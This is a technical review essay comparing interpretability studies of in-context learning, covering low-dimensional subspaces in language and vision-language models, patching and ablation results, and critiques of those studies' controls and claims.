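In *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* (2025), Yang, Cho and colleagues found that task vectors taken from a different query work poorly in the late layers of Llama 3.1 8B. They then trained vectors directly to produce correct answers, and some of these still worked when added in late layers. When they used the model's final matrix to translate the trained vectors into words, vectors from early layers gave unrelated words, while those from late layers gave words related to the task. *Unifying Attention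 Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry* (2025) describes a similar change in classification, where early layers separate the classes and later layers align the hidden states with the output vectors of the labels.

These trained vectors suggest a third possibility. Each was the same for every query, so it couldn't contain one particular answer, but it could favour a set of answers. A late patch might likewise make all languages more likely, and information about France already in the stream would then select "French". Such a patch would pass the test with two entities, even though it represents the relation only as a set of possible answers. The existing results can't show whether Tang and colleagues' subspace works this way or carries the single answer.

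### A subspace that persists across layers

In *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a subspace without fitting it to the answers, and it matters much earlier in the network. They mainly studied Llama 3.1 70B on a reverse dictionary task, where a prompt lists descriptions with their words, such as "dried grape ⇒ raisin", and ends with a new description. They used a fifth of the words in a database of 1,854 everyday objects for demonstrations and tested the model on the rest, so the answer was not in the prompt. Accuracy rose from 75% with one demonstration to 88% with 24.

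For each layer, they recorded the vectors at the query position for many descriptions and subtracted the average. The directions with the most variance changed quickly from layer to layer up to about layers 36 to 40, then stayed similar. They therefore looked for a shared subspace in layers 38 to 79, using generalised canonical correlation analysis. If $X_\ell$ contains the centred vectors from layer ℓ, this method solves

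$$\min_{G,\{W_\ell\}}\ \sum_\ell\lVert G-X_\ell W_\ell\rVert_F^2\qquad\text{with } G^\top G=I$$

G gives each description one set of coordinates, and $W_\ell$ maps the activations of layer ℓ to those coordinates as closely as possible. The method keeps a direction if the descriptions are arranged similarly along it in every layer.

To choose the number of dimensions, they shuffled the descriptions independently in each layer 500 times. This destroys real agreement between layers but leaves each layer's variance unchanged. They kept the components that agreed more strongly across layers than 95% of the shuffled ones, which left about 1,180 of the 8,192 dimensions.

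Agreement between layers doesn't show that the model uses these directions, because information in the residual stream stays in similar directions unless a later layer removes it. All the descriptions in one analysis follow the same demonstrations, so subtracting the average removes whatever they share, including the fact that the task is to name an object. This leaves mostly the differences between objects. The "conceptual subspace" is therefore better described as a representation of the inferred object than of the task.

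### Restoring, removing and transferring concepts

To test whether the model uses the subspace, Xu and colleagues corrupted the demonstrations' descriptions, their labels or the query by substituting mismatched text of the same length. They then restored only the part of the query position's vector that lay in the subspace, one layer at a time. If p is the probability of the correct word, the recovery is

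$$\frac{\log p_{\text{patched}}-\log p_{\text{corrupted}}}{\log p_{\text{clean}}-\log p_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

With 24 demonstrations, recovery from patching the subspace reached 91% when the descriptions were corrupted and 88% when the labels were corrupted, both around layer 40. When the query was corrupted, recovery reached 98% around layer 42 and was still 82% at layer 78. Patching random subspaces of the same size recovered much less.

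These percentages aren't comparable with those of Tang and colleagues, who measured accuracy. For example, if corruption lowers the probability of the correct word from 0.8 to 0.01, recovering 90% of the lost log-probability raises the probability only to 0.52, which recovers 64% of the lost probability.

If the subspace carries the object, the model recovers from a corrupted query because the patch supplies the object it could no longer infer. This can also explain the recovery from corrupted demonstrations, since the clean vector comes from a prompt with the same query and may already identify the right object by layer 40. The high recovery therefore doesn't show that the subspace contains the rule the demonstrations teach, although the demonstrations did help the model form the representation.

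Removing the subspace lowered the log-probability of the correct word by more than 1 in the most sensitive layers (around 44 to 45 and 77 to 78), which divides its probability by at least 2.7. The model could often still produce the word. Keeping only the subspace barely changed performance in most layers, but reduced it in the last few. The subspace thus contains nearly everything the later layers need from that position, but they can partly make up for its loss. They might do this by attending to the query and the demonstrations again, since the intervention changed only the vector at the last token.

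The final test transferred the difference between two objects from one set of demonstrations to another. For a moon and a raisin, for example, the method takes the difference between their coordinates under the first set, rotates it to fit the second set's subspace, and adds it to the raisin's vector under the second set. Xu and colleagues learned the rotation from one group of objects and tested it on others. In layer 44, the transfer shifted the log-probability of the first word relative to the second by 17.1 on average, close to the effect of a patch within one set of demonstrations. In layer 78, the shift was 10.4.

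This is good evidence that the differences between objects have a consistent form that the model uses across prompts. The result is also unlikely to be an artefact of one set of examples. But both prompts ask for an English word, so it doesn't separate the idea of a moon from the word "moon". Much more computation follows layer 40 of 80 than layer 30 of 32, and recovery drops sharply in layer 79. Xu and colleagues interpret this drop as a change from abstract processing to the choice of a word. Patching into a prompt that asks for words in another language would test this interpretation directly.

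### The heads that build and refine the subspace

Xu and colleagues next patched the output of each attention head and kept the heads that affected the correct word more than chance would explain. With corrupted demonstrations, these heads were mainly in layers 17 to 40. Many mattered for both descriptions and labels, which suggests that they combine the two. Those before layer 38 attended mostly to the demonstrations' descriptions, labels and the arrows separating them.

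When the query was corrupted, the important heads were in later layers. Those in roughly layers 33 to 42 attended strongly to the query, while a few in the last two layers attended mainly to the final arrow. From this, Xu and colleagues propose that earlier heads use the demonstrations to build the subspace, and later heads work within it to infer the object and produce its name.

They also measured how much each head contributed to the subspace, dividing the squared length of the head's output within the subspace by that of the full hidden state within it. They used the cosine between the two to measure whether they pointed the same way. In the early and middle layers, the important heads scored higher than other heads on both measures. In later layers, contributions were smaller but still well aligned. In Llama 3.1 70B, many heads contributed moderately, and no small group accounted for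 most of the total contribution.

The evidence for the building stage is less direct than the patching results for the subspace, because a head can write into the subspace and also affect the answer through other directions. To show that a head's effect depends on the subspace, Xu and colleagues would have to patch the head while keeping the subspace part of the residual stream fixed. They didn't report this test, but Gao and Gao did something similar when they held the attention queries constant.

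### Depth, dimension and controls

The two studies agree that part of the stream at the query position can restore most of an answer, but their subspaces differ greatly.

| | Tang and colleagues, Llama 3 8B | Xu and colleagues, Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | Layer 30 of 32 | Layers 38 to 79 of 80, strongest around 40 to 44 |
| Dimensions | 73 of 4,096 (1.8%) | 1,180 of 8,192 (14.4%) |
| Fitted to | Output vectors of the correct answers | Agreement between layers |
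| Other patches for comparison | Random subspace, subspace from another task, everything outside the subspace | Random subspace, patch within the same set of demonstrations |

Model size doesn't explain the difference in dimension, because Xu and colleagues found about 1,245 dimensions in Llama 3 8B, seventeen times as many as Tang and colleagues found in the same model. Tang and colleagues' method keeps directions that vary with a limited set of answers, while Xu and colleagues' method keeps every direction along which hundreds of objects differ consistently. When Xu and colleagues tried smaller and larger subspaces in the 70B model, recovery kept rising with size. Using 2,048 dimensions restored more than using the 1,180 they had chosen, so 1,180 isn't a limit on how many dimensions the model uses.

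The random control in both studies is fairly weak. In Llama 3 8B, 73 random dimensions contain on average only 1.8% of the squared difference between two vectors. Patching the span of the answers' output vectors would be a harder test. If that worked as well as patching the learned subspace, there would be little reason to say the learned subspace encodes the relation.

The same calculation affects Xu and colleagues' conclusion about scale. They found a smaller gap between the effects of patching the conceptual subspace and a random one in smaller models, and inferred that these models rely less on the conceptual subspace. But smaller models have narrower residual streams, and the method selected a similar or larger number of dimensions in them. The random subspace therefore covered a larger share of the stream, which made it a stronger control.

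| Model | Dimensions of the stream | Dimensions of the subspace | Average share in a random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8,192 | 1,180 | 14% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 5,120 | 1,221 | 24% |
| Llama 3 8B | 4,096 | 1,245 | 30% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3,584 | 1,292 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 2,048 | 1,537 | 75% |

In Qwen2.5 3B, random subspaces often did as well as the conceptual one or better. The random subspaces already contained three quarters of the difference, so a gap would have been hard to detect. Scale may still matter, because transfer between sets of demonstrations was also weaker in the smaller models, and the size of the random subspaces doesn't explain that. Comparing the models using subspaces that take up the same fraction of the residual stream would be a fairer test of scale.

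## A shared subspace of about ten dimensions for images

The subspaces for factual relations and inferred words came from tasks with no label to copy. In the preprint *Are In-Context Images Worth 10 Dimensions?* (September 2026), De Senneville, Bou and colleagues returned to classification with arbitrary labels, using images instead of text. They report that about ten directions are enough to compare a query with its demonstrations, and that the same directions work for very different kinds of image.

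### Nine labelled images and a query

Most of the experiments used Ministral 3 (3B), a vision-language model. Its vision encoder turns each image into a series of vectors, or image tokens, which a 26-layer language model processes along with the text. The residual stream has 3,072 dimensions. Each prompt contained three labelled images from each of three classes, followed by an unlabelled query. The classes in each prompt came from one of ten datasets, which together had about 2,000 classes and covered subjects such as satellite images, textures, flowers, pets and aircraft.

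The labels were "Rud", "Baz" and "Gip". The researchers avoided "foo" and "bar" because these words often occur together. When the first demonstration had one of them as its label, Ministral 3 (8B) gave the other a 48.9% probability of being the next label, compared with 0.0% for "Rud" and "Baz". "Foo" and "bar" may therefore have contributed to the order effects in earlier experiments.

With one labelled image per class, Ministral 3 (3B) was right 34.4% of the time, about chance for three labels. Accuracy rose to 77.2% with two images per class and 82.4% with three. This jump resembles the gate that Gao and Gao found in Qwen, which seldom retrieved a label until one had occurred twice, but de Senneville and colleagues didn't test for a gate.

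To find where the model represents the classes, they used a nearest-centroid classifier, as Cho and colleagues had. It computed a centroid $\mu_k$ for each class from the labelled images in the same prompt, then chose the class whose centroid had the largest dot product $x_q^\top\mu_k$ with the query's vector $x_q$. The classifier was about as accurate as the model itself in most layers when it used averaged image tokens, but close to chance when it used forerunner tokens (here the colon after "label"). This is puzzling because the model predicts the label from the forerunner token.

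De Senneville and colleagues say that the classes are not linearly separable at the forerunner tokens, but the test doesn't show this. A dot product over all dimensions can fail even when a suitable projection would succeed, as it did in the earlier two-coordinate example, where topic outweighed sentiment.

### One projection for many tasks

To find such a projection, they froze the model and trained a matrix Φ for each layer. It maps the forerunner vector h to $z=\Phi h$, which has 128 dimensions, the same as an attention head. With the centroids computed from these shorter vectors, the loss for one task is

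$$\mathcal L=\sum_k\left(z_q^\top\mu_k-t_k\right)^2$$

where $t_k$ is 1 for the query's class and 0 for the others. If the three dot products are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the first class is correct, the loss is 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.14. Training used 32,768 tasks from all ten datasets, so each Φ had to find directions that work for many tasks.

A forerunner token comes before its own image's label, so it cannot contain that label, but it can contain earlier labels and, in late layers, the model's prediction. The projection could therefore succeed by reading a copied label. To rule this out, the researchers assigned the labels in the prompts at random and retrained the projections. Accuracy barely changed up to layer 16, where it peaked, but in later layers it was higher with correct labels. The directions at layer 16 must therefore carry information about the images themselves. Tang and colleagues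 had no comparable test to separate the relation from the answer.

At its peak, the projection classified about 90% of queries correctly, better than the model. This comparison favours the projection, which had thousands of training tasks. The same group had found a similar gap in Qwen2-VL in *Unlocking Few-Shot Capabilities in LVLMs via Prompt Conditioning and Head Selection* (de Senneville, Bou and colleagues, 2026), where about a quarter of the attention heads gave a simple classifier better information than the model's final vector did. But they ranked the heads by accuracy separately for each task, which inflates the best scores in the same way as Cho and colleagues' choice of the best head for each prompt.

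### How firm is the figure of ten?

The effective dimension of Φ at layer 16, measured as the participation ratio of the eigenvalues of $\Phi^\top\Phi$, was 10.2. The ten largest eigenvalues made up 91% of the total. By the same measure, the weight matrices of an average attention head had an effective dimension of about 90 out of a possible 128.

The comparison with attention heads is uneven, because heads have to process all kinds of text and images. Training Φ also included weight decay, which penalises the sum of its squared weights. This sum equals the sum of the eigenvalues of $\Phi^\top\Phi$, so the penalty favours solutions with few large eigenvalues. A better comparison is a projection trained the same way on the image tokens that enter the language model. That projection had an effective dimension of 32, and weight decay alone can't explain the difference between 32 and 10.

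The number of dimensions was fairly stable when de Senneville and colleagues changed the training tasks. For image tokens in layer 15 it was 9.7, and it rose to about 11 when each task had four classes with four images each. Training on textures alone also gave 9.7, while training on aircraft alone gave 6.6. Between layers 7 and 15, the projection trained on textures became better at classifying aircraft, and the one trained on aircraft became better at classifying textures, but each remained better on its own dataset. The subspace is therefore partly shared and partly specific to the training images. The researchers don't describe setting any classes aside for testing, so this transfer between datasets is important evidence that the projection learned more than the classes it was trained on.

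The number of classes explains the single direction in Gao and Gao's two-class tasks, but it doesn't explain why there are only about ten dimensions here. One projection had to separate thousands of combinations of classes, and nothing limited it to ten directions.

### Removing and doubling the directions

To test whether the model uses these directions, de Senneville and colleagues changed the residual stream after layer 16 at every token. If the columns of V are the 15 strongest directions of Φ, then

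$$h_{\text{removed}}=(I-VV^\top)h,\qquad h_{\text{doubled}}=(I+VV^\top)h$$

The first equation removes the part of h along those directions, and the second doubles it. The table gives the resulting changes in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Labelled images per class | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the intact model | 34.4% | 77.2% | 82.4% | 84.2% | 85.4% |
| 15 directions removed | −7.1 | −10.8 | −12.9 | −12.0 | −10.6 |
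| 15 directions doubled | +7.5 | +4.7 | +3.9 | +3.0 | +2.9 |
| 128 random directions removed | −0.4 | −1.2 | −1.9 | −2.5 | −2.2 |

With three images per class, removing the 15 directions lowered accuracy to 69.5%, so the model lost about a quarter of its advantage over guessing but still scored more than twice chance. This shows that the model needs the subspace for full accuracy, but it doesn't support De Senneville and colleagues' stronger claim that the subspace is necessary to the model's ability to classify images in context.

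One reason may be that the image tokens represent the same classes in different, nearly perpendicular directions. Removing the text directions leaves that class information in place, so later layers could copy it to the text tokens again. With three images per class, removing the 15 directions only at the forerunner tokens lowered performance by just 0.9 points. The researchers suggest that later layers restore the information from other text tokens. Repeating the removal after every later layer would test this and give a better estimate of how much the model depends on the subspace.

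The random control is again weak, because 128 random directions contain on average only 4% of a vector's squared length. The gain from doubling is stronger evidence, because general damage to the residual stream is unlikely to raise accuracy.

Other tasks provide further evidence against general damage. The researchers removed or doubled all 128 directions of Φ on seven benchmarks, with two demonstrations per class.

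| Task | Intact accuracy | Removed | Doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify images by names given in the prompt (Open MI) | 84.0% | −11.0 | +11.5 |
| Judge whether an image and request are harmful (VLGuard) | 63.0% | −17.0 | +6.0 |
| Judge whether a question about a photo is answerable (VizWiz) | 72.0% | −4.0 | +1.5 |
| Judge whether two images match (Matching MI) | 81.0% | +6.5 | −4.0 |
| Judge whether a caption fits an image (SugarCrepe) | 57.5% | +5.5 | −3.0 |
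| Judge whether a claim about an image is false (MHaluBench) | 75.0% | +3.0 | −5.5 |
| Judge whether a caption fits an image (NaturalBench) | 61.0% | −2.0 | −1.0 |

In the last four tasks, the model has to compare two things within the query, such as an image and a caption. A demonstration that looks like the query may have a different answer, so copying its label can give the wrong answer. Removing the subspace improved accuracy in three of these tasks, as expected if the model uses the subspace to compare the query with the demonstrations. Each benchmark had only about 200 items, so changes of one or two points mean little, but the larger changes fit this explanation well.

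### From image tokens to text tokens

De Senneville and colleagues propose that the subspace forms in two steps: the model first compresses the information in the image tokens, then copies it to the text tokens.

They first trained separate projections on the average of each image's tokens. The effective dimension fell from 32 at the input to about 10 in layer 15, while accuracy stayed about the same. Using only the ten strongest directions, classification made 29% fewer errors in layer 15 than at the input. Accuracy was four percentage points higher, which implies that the error rate fell from about 14% to 10%. The full vectors did not classify better in layer 15 than at the input, so the model had concentrated the class information without adding to it.

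For the second step, they compared interventions just before and after layer 16. Each removal in this table covers 128 directions.

| Intervention | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Remove the text directions after layer 15 | −3.2 |
| Remove the image directions after layer 15 | −6.4 |
| Block attention from text tokens to image tokens in layer 16 | −5.2 |
| Remove the text directions after layer 16 | −11.4 |

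Layer 16 helps transfer the information to the text tokens, but some of it probably arrives earlier. Blocking attention in layer 16 did less than half as much harm as removing the text directions afterwards, while the harm should be about equal if all the information arrived in that layer. The three heads in layer 16 that attend most to the query image focus largely on a few fixed positions, whatever the image shows. Tokens at these positions classify images unusually well. Since the image and text directions are nearly perpendicular, the heads must change the direction of the information as they copy it.

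### Keeping similarities in fewer dimensions

Assigning labels at random did not disturb the compression, so it can't depend on the labels. De Senneville and colleagues suggest that it depends on comparisons between the images. A nearest-centroid score is an average of dot products between the query and the labelled images, so vectors with fewer dimensions but the same dot products give the same classification. For example, the vectors (3, 4, 0) and (3, 4, 5) have squared lengths 25 and 50 and a dot product of 25, and so do the two-dimensional vectors (5, 0) and (5, 5). In general, M dimensions are enough to preserve the dot products among M image vectors.

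They show how attention could find such vectors. Each example i has an original vector $x_i$, which stays fixed, and a compressed vector $z_i$, which every layer updates. The error to minimise, and one step of gradient descent with step size η, are

$$\mathcal E=\tfrac14\sum_{i,j}\left(z_i^\top z_j-x_i^\top x_j\right)^2,\qquad z_i\leftarrow z_i+\eta\sum_j\left(x_i^\top x_j-z_i^\top z_j\right)z_j$$

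One layer of attention without a softmax can compute this step. Its query-key matrix takes the dot product of the original vectors and subtracts the dot product of the compressed ones, and its value-output matrix copies $z_j$ multiplied by η. If two original vectors have a dot product of 0.8 and their compressed versions have one of 0.2, the difference is 0.6 and $z_i$ moves towards $z_j$. If the compressed vectors have the larger dot product, $z_i$ moves away from $z_j$.

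The researchers prove that the error falls exponentially to zero over many layers, and they verify the proof in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. They assume that every example can attend to every other, that η is small, and that there are at least as many compressed dimensions as examples. The result matches the examples' coordinates along their principal components, up to a rotation. But with that many dimensions, the method doesn't have to discard any principal components.

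*Why do similarity matching objectives lead to Hebbian/anti-Hebbian networks?* (Pehlevan, Sengupta and Chklovskii, 2017) shows that when there are more than k examples but only k dimensions, projecting onto the k strongest principal components minimises the same error. The number of images in a prompt doesn't determine the effective dimension, which was about ten in the main experiment, with ten images in each prompt, but only about 11 with 17 images.

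De Senneville and colleagues also ran simulations with weights set by hand. These reduced nine random vectors from 1,024 dimensions to 32, with a relative error below 0.00001 after 16 layers. The method still worked when examples could attend only to earlier ones, or with a softmax if the data were centred and the update rescaled. But random vectors with so many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, which makes the problem easy. The error eventually shrinks as $e^{-4\eta\lambda\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the number of layers and $\lambda$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix of dot products. With $\eta = 0.3$ and 16 layers, this factor is about 0.0000002 for $\lambda = 0.8$ and 0.15 for $\lambda = 0.1$. The matrix for images of similar flowers would have some small eigenvalues, so an exact match could take many more layers. The strongest components converge first, though, and they may be enough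 for classification.

The paper presents this as the first demonstration that linear transformers can project examples onto the principal components of their context. The claim is fairly narrow, because He, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Spectral Methods by Transformers*, had already constructed a transformer that computes principal directions using a different kind of attention. Neither construction shows that training would produce its weights. In *Attention-based PCA*, Maulen-Soto and Boyer (2026) prove that a simplified attention layer trained to reconstruct its inputs learns to compare them along the direction of greatest variance.

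### Does the model compress images this way?

To look for a similar process in Ministral, de Senneville and colleagues scored each head by how well its value-output matrix maps the image subspace of one layer onto that of the next. They selected the top 2%, about 17 of the 832 heads. Most were before layer 15. Layers with many of these heads also had more attention between images, although the score doesn't depend on attention.

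They then blocked these heads' attention from each image to the others and retrained the projections, with randomly selected heads as a control. The gain in accuracy with ten dimensions disappeared, which is good evidence that the compression depends on comparing images within the prompt.

The evidence for gradient descent is weaker. The score tests only the value-output matrix, but the construction also requires a query-key matrix that subtracts one similarity from another. In the printed examples, two of the heads attend mainly to similar images. Heads that averaged each image with similar ones, without computing any error, could also bring the members of a class closer together. In the construction, attention between two images should fall to zero once their compressed similarity matches the original, so measuring whether it does would help distinguish the two explanations. De Senneville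 and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't identified their theoretical circuit in a trained model.

### Heads that find similar images

If the model uses the subspace for label copying, heads after layer 16 should attend to demonstrations of the query's class. The researchers counted a head as an induction head if it was among the 5% of heads that attended most from the query position to the labels. The number of these heads rose sharply just after layer 16.

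They also used each head's attention as a classifier, choosing the class whose demonstrations received the most attention from the query position. After the subspace had formed, 14.8% of all heads and 23.3% of induction heads were more than 80% accurate. Unlike Cho and colleagues' best head, each of these heads had to be accurate across many tasks. Removing the subspace at layer 16 reduced both shares to 1.4%. This links a small subspace directly to where heads attend, as the second and third claims of the label-copying hypothesis require.

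The change in these shares is much larger than the fall in the model's accuracy. Part of the difference may come from the 80% threshold, since a head that drops from 82% to 78% counts as lost. Many moderately accurate heads could also produce a good answer together if they make different mistakes.

The researchers suggest that a small subspace lets many heads compare images and still have room for other comparisons. A head of dimension 128 that needed 128 directions for images would have no capacity left for anything else. *Dissecting Multimodal In-Context Learning* (Huang, Roth and colleagues, 2026) provides some indirect support. Huang and colleagues trained small transformers on two types of artificial input and found that increasing the dimension of the second type lowered in-context accuracy, while adding a pretrained encoder for it helped. But they attribute this to poor alignment between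 the two types of input and didn't test whether heads run out of room.

### Other models and text

The effective dimension was similar in four other models.

| Model | Layer with the highest accuracy | Effective dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 (3B) | 16 of 26 | 10.2 |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 17 of 34 | 10.3 |
| Qwen 3 (4B) | 23 of 36 | 8.9 |
| Qwen 3.5 (4B) | 18 of 32 | 9.2 |
| Qwen 3.5 (9B) | 19 of 32 | 7.5 |

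The two Ministral models share a vision encoder, so their agreement is less surprising than that of the Qwen models. Three quarters of the layers in Qwen 3.5 use linear attention, yet a small subspace evidently still forms. But De Senneville and colleagues report the removal and attention tests only for Ministral 3 (3B), so it isn't clear whether the other models depend on their subspaces to the same extent.

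These dimensions are much lower than the hundred or so for Gao and Gao's matching subspace for text in Qwen3-4B. But that figure counts every direction equally, while the participation ratio gives little weight to weak directions.

The researchers also applied the projection trained on images to sentences from SST-2. In layer 16 of Ministral 3 (3B), sentiment classification from the forerunner tokens was close to chance in the full space and more accurate after projection. Directions learned from photographs therefore also carry some information about text classes. They didn't remove these directions on SST-2, so they haven't shown that the model uses them to classify text.
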